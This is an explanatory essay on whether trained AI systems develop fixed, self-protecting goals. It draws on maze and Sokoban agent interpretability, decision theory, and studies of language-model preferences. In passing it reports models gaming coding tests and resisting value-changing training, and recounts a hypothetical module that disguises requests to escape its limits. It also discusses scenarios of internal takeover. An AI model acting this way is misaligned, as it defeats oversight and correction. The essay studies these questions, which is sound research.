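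Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these eleven channels, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in them with values from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

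They could also steer the network by setting a single number in one channel to a high value. The network then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, though this didn't work for every location. On 13-by-13 mazes, the typical probability of each step towards a chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

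In another test, the researchers recorded how the layer's values changed when cheese appeared in a maze, then subtracted that change while the network was running. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar change drew it more strongly towards the top right corner. The two interventions didn't interfere with each other when applied together, as we might expect if the pulls towards the cheese and the corner are fairly separate.

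This is better evidence of an internal goal than behaviour alone could provide. But it is hard to tell whether the experiments changed the network's goal or only its representation of where the cheese was. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese signal often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A wrapper-mind could use a representation of the cheese's location just as well as a system whose values depend on context. The evidence against a wrapper-mind comes from the network's behaviour, which switches between two targets depending on what is nearby.

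A defender of wrapper-minds could say that this network's training was too uniform to be a fair test. Ruthenis used the same maze agents as an example and said that ideal training would lead them to pursue cheese instead of things that go with it. The CoinRun results suggest he may be right about what the agents would pursue. But an agent that always goes to the cheese could do so because a wrapper directs it or because its attraction to cheese has become the strongest of several, and training it on more varied mazes would not be enough to distinguish the two.

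### Planning in a Sokoban agent

Ruthenis's argument also predicts that training can produce planning that nobody built in. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found such planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push may make a level impossible to solve. The agent had no built-in model of the game or built-in search. Earlier work had found that agents of this design solve more levels when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning but might have another explanation.

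Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence what it does. They looked for evidence of each of these three abilities in turn.

They first tested whether the agent represents its future moves. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict two things about each square of the 8-by-8 board from the network's internal values at that square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each of the smallest probes had only 160 parameters, so it could hardly have been solving the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. So the agent's internal values must contain information about its later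 moves that a simple classifier can't read from the board alone.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually trace connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these maps develop as the agent computed. In one example, the agent marked out a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the short route was blocked. In others, it extended a path forwards from a box or backwards from a target, or worked on several paths at once. They compare the process to a search that runs from both ends in parallel.

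The agent's map of future moves helps to cause its behaviour, and is not just a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. Bush and colleagues showed this by altering the internal values that represented the plan, which steered the agent into forming and carrying out different plans. The plans emerged during training at the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time.

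This is good evidence of learned planning, and it fits the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues well. Every Sokoban level is a new puzzle, so responses tuned during training are of limited use. The agent also has a memory and runs three rounds of computation before each move, features they expected to make search easier to learn. In 2019 they thought learned optimisers would appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, but a fairly small network trained on 250 million moves now seems close to being one. It may not fully meet their definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective as well as a search, because the probes tested for plans and not for a stored standard by which the agent judges them.

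We can learn little about wrappers from the Sokoban agent, because it has only had one task. In these experiments, a planner that can only push boxes onto targets would look the same as a general planner controlled by a fixed goal. To tell them apart, we would need to study an agent that uses the same planner for several purposes and see what selects the purpose.

### Reward and goals in language models

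Language models have many purposes, and reinforcement learning now plays a large part in their training. Bush and colleagues compare the Sokoban agent, which drops a blocked route, with DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason in writing mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identifies a mistake and changes its approach partway through an answer. This is evidence that the model can revise a plan, but it doesn't show what goal the plan serves or whether the model's next answer serves the same goal.

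Some behaviour looks like the pursuit of reward itself. A model that has to write a program may copy the expected test results into its code, which earns the reward without doing the job. Turner argues that we shouldn't take this as evidence that the model is pursuing reward. The model has found an unintended way to pass the tests, just as the CoinRun agent found an unintended way to finish levels, and neither behaviour requires reward to be the system's goal. He points to an experiment where Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials.

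A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. If it writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a common idea about how AI systems think. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. Turner proposes offering a trained model a clear choice, across many kinds of task, between raising its reward signal without doing the task and doing the task without raising the signal. He would accept that he was wrong if a model reliably chose the signal, and tried to influence it directly, without anyone having instructed or specifically trained it to maximise reward. Such a model would have reward as a goal, but to show that it was a wrapper-mind, we would also need evidence that it pursued the same goal in its ordinary work and that nothing in its own reasoning could change that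 goal.

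## Whether a system with several or changing goals would settle on one

Even if training leaves a system with several goals, or with goals that change from one situation to the next, the system might later give itself a single fixed one. An AI that could edit its own code or design its successor would have some choice over its own or its successor's goals. An agent is reflectively stable if it would use that choice to keep its present goals and way of making decisions.

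### Why an agent protects a goal it already has

Suppose someone offers Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered, a pill that will make him want to kill. He refuses because he expects that he would then murder people, which he doesn't want now. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* uses this example to explain why a paperclip maximiser would refuse to stop wanting paperclips. If it keeps its goal, it might make 1,000 paperclips. If it switches to thumbtacks, it might make 2,000 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The maximiser compares the two futures by counting paperclips, so it keeps its goal. Omohundro (2008) concluded that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. In experiments, some language models have also acted to keep their existing values when they expected training to change them.

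The argument works only if the agent judges the future by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the possibility that highly intelligent systems would change their goals to something easier to achieve. An agent that scored each future by the goal it would have by then could do this. For example, it might adopt the goal of counting to ten because it could always achieve it.

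Gandhi also knows exactly what the pill will do, whereas people often travel, study or have children knowing that this will change their values in ways they can't foresee. They may expect to benefit, judged by their present values, or they may not mind becoming somewhat different people. Someone could therefore refuse the murder pill and still accept many other changes.

nostalgebraist agreed that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it, but pointed out that this doesn't explain why an agent would come to have a fixed goal in the first place. The Gandhi argument starts from an agent that already has one. It also assumes that the agent controls the change, whereas gradient descent alters a network's parameters whether or not the network's current goals favour the alteration.

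### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to modify their utility functions, because storing the function might take up a lot of resources or because the system might want other agents to believe its threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the second case.

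Suppose a paperclip maximiser needs wire from a supplier. The wire is enough for 10 paperclips, and the maximiser promises to send goods in return, which would leave it with 3 fewer paperclips. Once it has the wire, keeping the promise would only lose it those 3 paperclips, so it won't send the goods. The supplier foresees this and doesn't deliver. But suppose the maximiser first changes its utility function, in full view of the supplier, so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paperclips. It will now keep its promise, so the supplier delivers and the maximiser ends up with 7 paperclips instead of none, which makes the change a good idea by its original goal.

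Miller and colleagues argue that a maximiser may have a reason to change its utility function rather than just act as if it had, because the change itself can affect what other agents do. They think an agent will usually have such a reason only if it cares how other agents treat it and they can at least partly observe its utility function. An AI far more powerful than anything around it would have no such reason. A weaker one would do better still if it could fake the change, or secretly arrange to change back later, so other agents would look for evidence that is hard to fake.

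In one example, a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. The enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal of maximising paperclips.

A series of goal changes can also end badly by the standard of the first goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. So that they can trust each other, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. A powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Both agree, because they expect the extra thumbtacks to outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved of each change at the time.

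To prevent this, it could have made its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later change that was worse by its original goal. But its ally would then have less reason to trust it.

These cases show that keeping a goal fixed isn't always the best way to achieve it. Nothing inside a wrapper-mind can change its goal, so it couldn't make the deal with the supplier in this way. But the agents that Miller and colleagues describe change a goal only when the change serves the goal they have at the time, so they aren't open-minded in the way nostalgebraist hoped an AGI might be. Telling a paperclip maximiser of this kind that paperclips don't matter would have no effect on it.

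### Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice

In a comment under the first post, Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, answered nostalgebraist's question about where fixed goals come from. He thought goals might well start out unstable and become more stable over time, because an agent that keeps pursuing the same thing has more influence on the future. An agent can move in that direction without already having a stable goal, because at every moment it can see that having one would be best, even though its view of which goal that should be changes.

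Bensinger compares an agent whose goals change over time to a group of rival agents. His example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice and werewolf-Alice want very different things, so human-Alice has reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure. The two could also agree to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise between their goals. Both would tend to prefer this to repeatedly undoing what the other does.

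To put numbers on this, suppose Alice is human one week and a werewolf the next, and the switch controls a light. Human-Alice wants the light on, mainly in the evening. Werewolf-Alice wants it off, mainly after midnight. Both care about every week, including those when the other is in control. Their utilities per week are:

| | Human-Alice | Werewolf-Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 8 | 0 |
| Always off | 0 | 8 |
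| On in the evening, off after midnight | 6 | 6 |
| Off in the evening, on after midnight | 2 | 2 |

If they fight, the light is always on in human weeks and always off in werewolf weeks, so each gets an average of 4 points a week. If each also loses 1 point a week to broken locks and repairs, that leaves 3. Under the compromise in the third row, each gets 6. Of the 3 points each gains, 1 comes from ending the fight and 2 come from giving each the hours she cares about most.

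Human-Alice would do better still without the werewolf, since the light would then stay on and she would get 8 a week. Suppose that if they don't agree, one of them will soon take permanent control. Ignoring any losses from the struggle, human-Alice prefers fighting to agreeing only if her probability of winning is above 75%, because 0.75 × 8 = 6. We should therefore expect a compromise between goals of roughly equal power and a takeover when one is much stronger, and in both cases the goals would stop alternating.

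The compromise also has to be one that neither side can undo. Otherwise, once a human week begins, human-Alice could leave the light on after midnight and get 8 instead of 6 for that week. An agent built to carry out such a compromise forever would be close to a wrapper-mind.

Alice's goals conflict, and each of her forms cares about what happens while the other is in control. Changing goals often lack these two features. If human-Alice cared about the light only in her own weeks, and werewolf-Alice only in hers, they would have nothing to fight over. Someone who wants food at noon and company in the evening is more like this. A child who loves spaceships doesn't usually try to make sure she will still love them at thirty. Another commenter suggested that the parts of a system might prefer to give way to other parts under certain conditions. Such a system could keep changing its goals without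 any of them giving it a reason to stop.

### The weighted sum behind a compromise

The compromise over the light maximises the sum of the two utilities, with equal weight on each. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi generalises this. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. If the parties agree about the probabilities of outcomes, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the expected value of

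w₁U₁ + w₂U₂,

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions and the weights, w₁ and w₂, are fixed numbers that are not negative and add up to 1.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a geometric proof. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities for the two parties. The parties can also choose between policies by lottery, so every point on the straight line between two policies is available. The available points therefore form a shape with no dents. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge of this shape, where we can draw a straight line that touches the shape at that point without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the weights on the two parties' utilities.

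In Alice's case, the third row of the table is best whenever human-Alice's weight is between 1/4 and 3/4. Above 3/4, leaving the light on all the time gives the highest weighted sum. This is Pareto-optimal too, since any change would make human-Alice worse off. Critch points out that a policy can be Pareto-optimal even if it ignores one party completely, so the theorem doesn't determine which weights the parties will agree on, or whether they will agree at all.

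A weighted sum of utility functions is itself a utility function. If several utility maximisers with the same beliefs make an efficient agreement, the group can be represented as a single utility maximiser. This result gives some support to the idea that a system with several goals would come to act as if it had only one. John and David's contract over pizza also turned a committee into something closer to a single maximiser, but its purpose was to complete one agent's incomplete preferences.

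### When the parties disagree about the facts

Critch also proved that the weights can't stay fixed if the parties have different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with two people who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but the first is 90% sure that it will be red and the second is 90% sure that it will be green.

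The owners could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which is worth 20 to each. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to the first owner if the cake is red and to the second if it is green. Each owner then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that maximised a fixed weighted sum would never act this way. Whatever the cake's colour, it would give the whole cake to the second owner if the first owner's weight were below 1/3, cut it in half if the weight were between 1/3 and 2/3, and give it all to the first owner if the weight were above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these options tie for best, but no weight makes giving everything to the first owner tie for best with giving everything to the second, so the robot couldn't follow the bet even by using colour to break ties.

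Critch showed that a Pareto-optimal policy instead chooses actions that maximise

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂[U₂].

Here o is everything the robot has observed so far, P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first party's beliefs (given the robot's actions), and E₁ is an average under those same beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second party. The party that predicted the observations better therefore gets more weight from then on.

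Suppose the two owners start with equal weights and the cake is red. The first owner's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the second's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The first owner now has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives the first owner the whole cake.

A milder disagreement may not change anything at first. If each owner were only 60% sure, the bet would be worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, less than half a cake is worth. Seeing a red cake would raise the first owner's share of the weight to only 60%, so the robot would still cut it in half. But suppose the robot sees two colours before it decides, and each owner thinks that each colour has an independent 60% chance of being the one they expect. Two reds would then raise the first owner's share to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%, which is enough for the robot to give them the whole cake.

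Critch shows that such a robot's policy is also optimal for a single invented problem, in which a hidden coin toss decides both whose beliefs are true and whose utility function counts. In that problem, the robot's changing priorities are ordinary updates of its beliefs about how the coin landed. Although no fixed weighted sum of the owners' utilities fits its behaviour, a fixed utility function does if we count the result of the imaginary toss as part of the outcome.

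A system like this might still be a wrapper-mind, because its starting weights and the rule for changing them could both be fixed for ever. From outside, though, it might seem to change its values in response to experience. Critch suggests that if people contain something like this process, shifting towards one utility function might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

The system would be a wrapper-mind only if nothing inside it could reopen the agreement. Once the cake turns out to be red, the second owner has good reason to demand a new deal. Critch and Russell mention that such contracts work only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The parts of one mind may share so much information that they rarely do, in which case the weights would again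 be fixed.

### Values that admit new values

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, replied to nostalgebraist by objecting to the assumption that an agent's values are a short list of separate items. He thinks real learning systems have something closer to a continuous spread of possible values, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the system meets new situations.

According to Pope, an agent can have reason to acquire a new value. Suppose a woman has ordinary values, such as not stealing and being kind, and has to decide which charity to support. Her existing values don't help much, so she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. This would let her compare charities, but it also applies to matters her old values already covered, and it might require her to steal if the money would do more good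 elsewhere.

Pope describes what follows as a negotiation. The woman looks for situations in which utilitarianism conflicts strongly with her old values. When she finds one, she can modify the new value, limit where it applies or reject it. She might end up with a version of utilitarianism in which she follows the general rules that would do the most good. Pope thinks that much of moral philosophy works this way, and that something similar would happen in any learning system that can acquire values.

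Pope distinguishes this from what he calls value reflection, in which an agent looks for better trade-offs among the values it already has. His view of value reflection is close to Bensinger's. He thinks that if the parts of a system are rational enough, they should agree on a Pareto-optimal policy that makes the system act as though it had a utility function. But Bensinger thinks the parts have reason to lock in that agreement, while Pope thinks new situations keep giving them reason to admit new members.

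Pope's account explains how values could keep developing, but it also does much to protect the old ones. The woman tests utilitarianism against what she already cares about, and rejects it if she can't make it fit. This resembles Gandhi's reason for refusing the pill. Her values could still change greatly over time, because she tests each new value only against her current ones. The former paperclip maximiser came to hate paperclips in a similar way, through a series of steps that it approved one by one. If she foresaw such a change, she might want to prevent it, which would give her a reason to stop admitting new values. But she might also care about continuing to learn what matters, and Pope's account is more plausible for an agent that does.

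Pope agreed with nostalgebraist that an AGI trained on complex rewards would be morally uncertain by default. He was less sure that people could persuade an AGI much smarter than themselves.

### A takeover from within

One strong goal might also take control without any negotiation. In *Wildfire of strategicness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (TsviBT) imagines a mind that could achieve many difficult goals in many fields but doesn't push hard for any of them. Then a small part of the mind begins to act strategically. In every field it can reach, this part picks the actions that it predicts will move the long-term future towards one particular outcome. Benson-Tilsen compares the mind to a forest full of dry wood and the strategic part to a spark.

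The other parts are useful for achieving goals, so the strategic part can use them, and each one it takes over helps it take over more. The other parts don't push hard for anything, so they seem unlikely to resist. To stop the takeover reliably, they would have to anticipate all the ways it could spread. That takes a lot of strategic thinking, and the same knowledge could help the takeover succeed.

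This argument is awkward for nostalgebraist, who thinks an AGI's abilities would work equally well for many different goals. If so, they would also work for a goal that the AGI acquired late and that served no other goal.

TsviBT says the argument is far from conclusive and suggests it might fail because a creative mind may have to stay open to new ideas. The process that makes the mind creative would then also make it resist any part that would shut new ideas out. A commenter objected that even if a mind as a whole doesn't push for goals, some of its parts might. That fits Pope's view that every value pushes for something in the situations where it applies. Values that push for different things can roughly cancel out and still resist a new value that threatens them all.

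TsviBT conceded in reply that a mind could also be so tangled that a newcomer couldn't use its parts separately, though he expects minds generally to become less tangled. How tangled trained networks are is partly an empirical question. In the maze network, for example, the pulls towards the cheese and the corner seemed fairly separate.

When another commenter asked for a mechanism, TsviBT told a story, which he said wasn't meant to be realistic, about a strategic module inside a computer system. The module disguises its requests as coming from other modules, learns how they respond, and uses them to escape its limits on memory and computing power. The story shows how each ability the module gains could make the next easier to gain, but the module already tries to gain control at the start, so the story doesn't explain where that drive comes from. Other commenters offered real cases, such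 as office politics spreading through a university or an aimless student converting to an ambitious ideology. TsviBT didn't think these went far enough. In his experience, students who join such a movement still pursue its aims in a fairly narrow range of ways.

### Satisficers

Several of these arguments rely on a stronger claim, that any agent whose behaviour doesn't optimise some goal function will want to rewrite itself. One commenter on nostalgebraist's first post stated it but stressed that it isn't a theorem, and hoped it was false. The commenter suggested one possible exception, a satisficer, which is an agent that accepts any option that is good enough.

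Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan that it expects to yield at least 90 paperclips. It expects 95 if it stays as it is, while turning itself into a maximiser might yield 100. Both plans meet the threshold, so it has no reason to prefer either. Its goal therefore allows it to keep its current design but doesn't require it to, which is weaker than reflective stability.

If the satisficer has a hundred opportunities to redesign itself, and each carries a 1% chance that it picks a maximising design, the probability that it becomes a maximiser at some point is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Once it is a maximiser, it has the usual reason to stay one. We could prevent this by giving the satisficer a preference against becoming or building a maximiser, but its stability would then come from that preference rather than from satisficing.

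### Becoming a wrapper-mind and building one

A satisficer could build a separate maximiser to get a job done without changing itself. Vladimir Nesov commented that nostalgebraist's second post seemed to confuse the question of whether human values work like a wrapper-mind's goal with the question of whether AGIs would eventually become or build wrapper-minds. He thought the post was mostly about the first question, whereas the risk from AI depends mostly on the second. In his view, the danger probably starts with AGIs that aren't wrapper-minds, but if they gain control of the future, the wrapper-minds they become or create may determine what it looks like. Even if nostalgebraist is right about how human values work, and right that the first AGIs will be similar, that would not rule out a future shaped by wrapper-minds.

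Nesov expects AGIs to build wrapper-minds because he thinks these are the best means of achieving goals on a very large scale. He considers it possible that an AGI would never build one, but terribly wasteful, because it would leave most of the universe's resources unused or use them inefficiently. Turner replied that he doubted wrapper-minds are best at achieving goals, at least if they search all possible plans for the one that scores highest.

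Even if Nesov is right about efficiency, the builder has to decide which goal to give the wrapper-mind. A paperclip maximiser could give it its own goal, but an AGI whose values are still developing would have a reason to wait, because anything it built now would go on pursuing its present values after those values had changed. Nesov expects AGIs without clear goals to have a shared interest in a long period of reflection before they settle on detailed ones. But waiting is risky if a rival might build a wrapper-mind first, and an AGI that feared this might fix its goals before it was ready.

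## How consistent the preferences of trained language models are

Nobody can yet watch an AGI decide whether to fix its goals, but researchers can ask today's language models what they prefer and see what they do. Each of the four properties of a wrapper-mind predicts something about such a model:

1. If it had a single terminal goal, its choices on every subject would fit one ranking of outcomes.
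2. If the goal never changed, the ranking would be the same at the end of a long job as at the start, and the same in French as in English.
3. If an outermost process used the model's abilities to serve the goal, the model would act on the ranking as well as state it.
4. If control ran one way only, nothing in its context (the text it has in front of it) could change what it was after.

A wrapper-mind could fail these tests by hiding its goal or by playing whatever role its users asked for. A model that isn't a wrapper-mind could also pass the first test, because a single ranking may combine many separate values, as the compromise over Alice's light did.

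### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the first prediction on 23 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward one letter.

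Models don't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues used a random utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies each time the question comes up, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a kayak, a horse and an apartment have means of 0, 1 and 2, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives an 84% chance of choosing the horse over the kayak, and the same chance of choosing the apartment over the horse. It also gives a 98% chance of choosing the apartment over the kayak. If a language model chose the kayak half the time in that last comparison, these utilities wouldn't fit its choices.

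As models became more capable, the fit improved steadily and circular preferences became rarer. If a model chose at random between every pair of outcomes, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like the diner's toppings. For the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

The study also added lotteries to the outcomes to test whether models value a lottery at its expected utility. The difference between a lottery's fitted utility and its expected utility was smaller in more capable models. This was also true when a model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when it compared a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election with victories by particular candidates. In that test, the correlation between the size of the difference and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was −0.68.

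This test is stricter than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in one respect. It derives utilities from how often a model picks one sure outcome over another, whereas they derived utilities from choices between lotteries. An agent could satisfy all four axioms even if how often it picked each sure outcome followed a different scale. But the result is a trend towards expected utility, with some error remaining.

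A good fit also doesn't show which outcomes a model values for their own sake. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good ending. In larger models, the utility of a starting point depended more closely on where it was likely to lead. This pattern disappeared when they made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion. The ranking therefore seems to include both means and ends, and there could be any number of ends.

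### What a forced choice hides

Mazeika and colleagues also treated larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness. But completeness doesn't require decisiveness, since an agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would also have complete preferences. And a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate a preferential gap.

In one example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". As evidence, they show that utilities fit much better if they average over both orders, which turns these answers into an even split between the two options.

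But a preferential gap could produce the same answers. A person with no settled view on money and cars might also take the $10,000 or refuse the $1,000. As with the Fabergé egg, a small improvement, say to $3,100, would help tell the two apart. The effect would be slight if choices were noisy, so the test would need many repetitions.

Mazeika and colleagues claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they fitted the curve U(N) = a·ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then worked out which numbers of lives had equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so a slight preference becomes a large ratio when a is small. If a were 0.2, for example, a gap of 0.46 between the two values of b would produce a rate of ten to one. With the variances in the kayak example, the model would then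 choose the Japanese lives over the same number of American lives only 68% of the time.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from how researchers ask the question.

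*Utility Engineering* partly anticipates this objection, saying that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly, but that its choices as a whole reveal the preference. Both findings could be right if GPT-4o has learned a rule that all lives count equally, along with weak associations that decide the answer when it can't apply the rule. In that case, it is misleading to say that the model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, because nothing in the experiment shows that the associations would outweigh the rule in a real decision.

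Khan and colleagues also found that question format affects models' answers on other subjects. They gave five models 180 questions from opinion surveys. Listing the answers in reverse order, or asking for a number instead of the full text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries where people had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In another test, models compared versions of a cover letter that conveyed different cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect when the letters differed in long-term orientation (an effect size of 0.77) and almost none when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy (0.015).

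Mazeika and colleagues report much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question and relabelled the options. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The two papers may conflict less than they appear to, because a list that includes both an asteroid strike and a free kayak provides many easy comparisons, which keep the correlation high even if the model's choices between similar options change. Khan and colleagues studied choices between similar options, such as cover letters with the same content and lives that differ only in nationality.

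### Newer models and several rankings

The basic result also holds for newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.6-Plus. On average, the fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The figure was similar for the smallest model named, Qwen3.5-9B, at 93.6%.

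But the study fitted a separate ranking for each of four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. It therefore shows that each model's preferences are consistent within each subject. The first wrapper property predicts more than this, because a single goal would also determine how much a change in policy is worth compared with the welfare of an animal.

Even within one subject, a low rate of circular preferences doesn't guarantee a single ranking. Suppose a model ranks three options in the order A, B, C 60% of the time, C, A, B 20% of the time, and B, C, A the other 20%. It then prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 60% of the time. Its majority choices fit the order A, B, C, so they aren't circular. But if the model scored the options on a single scale, with the same amount of noise for each, A would be further above C than above B, and the model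 would choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) looked for violations of this condition, which statisticians call strong stochastic transitivity. It found significant levels of violations in every model and dataset it tested, and a single ranking with uniform noise could not explain them in any case. The random utility model that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ between outcomes. It can produce a milder violation, such as probabilities of 99%, 64% and 76%, but not the 80%, 80% and 60% in our example. A language model can therefore have almost no circular preferences and still behave more like an agent that switches between several rankings than like one with a single ranking.

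Language models are also inconsistent when they estimate other people's preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) studied numerical judgements, such as how much a given person would pay for something. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, it found large inconsistencies in six models, so no single utility function could reproduce their judgements. This is a problem for an AI assistant that relies on such estimates to act for its user, but it is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

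### From answers to actions

If a wrapper directs everything a model does, the model's actions should follow the same ranking as its answers. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which we infer from what they choose when the choice has consequences.

Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. So the utilities predict more than choices between "A" and "B", but the question was hypothetical and the model only had to name a painting.

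*Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the values that models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete scenarios. How well the two match depends on which questions allow a neutral answer. Allowing neutral answers about abstract values filtered out weak preferences, and the remaining ones matched the model's forced choices in the scenarios much better. When models could answer neutrally in the scenarios, many consistently chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A researcher could therefore find a close match or no match in the same model, depending on the answers allowed. The scenarios are also only descriptions, so the preferences they reveal are weaker evidence than actions with real effects.

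*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tested twenty models from ten companies, requiring them to carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences about which questions to answer and which occupational tasks to do. For instance, they tended to avoid obscene questions and ones specific to a region. The paper suggests that many of these preferences are hard to explain by what the models' training rewarded. This fits Turner's view that a trained system needn't care about its reward, and it counts somewhat against the idea that training pushes each system towards pursuing its own score. But a model can prefer some tasks over others without having a goal that governs how it does them.

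*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. A ranking that predicts a model's answers very well may therefore have much less influence on its work. Similarly, a person can have firm views about which charities deserve support without working harder when a good one stands to benefit. The gap is evidence against the third property, but it may also mean that the questionnaire didn't measure what the model really cares about.

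### Systematic and random errors

Another approach is to give a model the same task many times and see whether it fails in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a system pursuing the wrong goal should make the same mistake repeatedly, whereas a system with no stable aim should make different ones. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

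Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when a model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average.

For example, suppose two models each make four attempts to fix a program. Four automatic tests each score an attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. Every attempt by either model passes three tests and fails one, so both models have an average squared error of 1/4.

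- The first model always fails the last test. Its average result is (1, 1, 1, 0) and its attempts never depart from that. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.
- The second model fails a different test each time. Its average result is ¾ on every test, which gives a squared bias of (¼)² = 1/16. The other 3/16 of the error is variance, so its error-incoherence is ¾.

Hägele and colleagues applied this measure to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. They usually took at least 30 samples per question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took.

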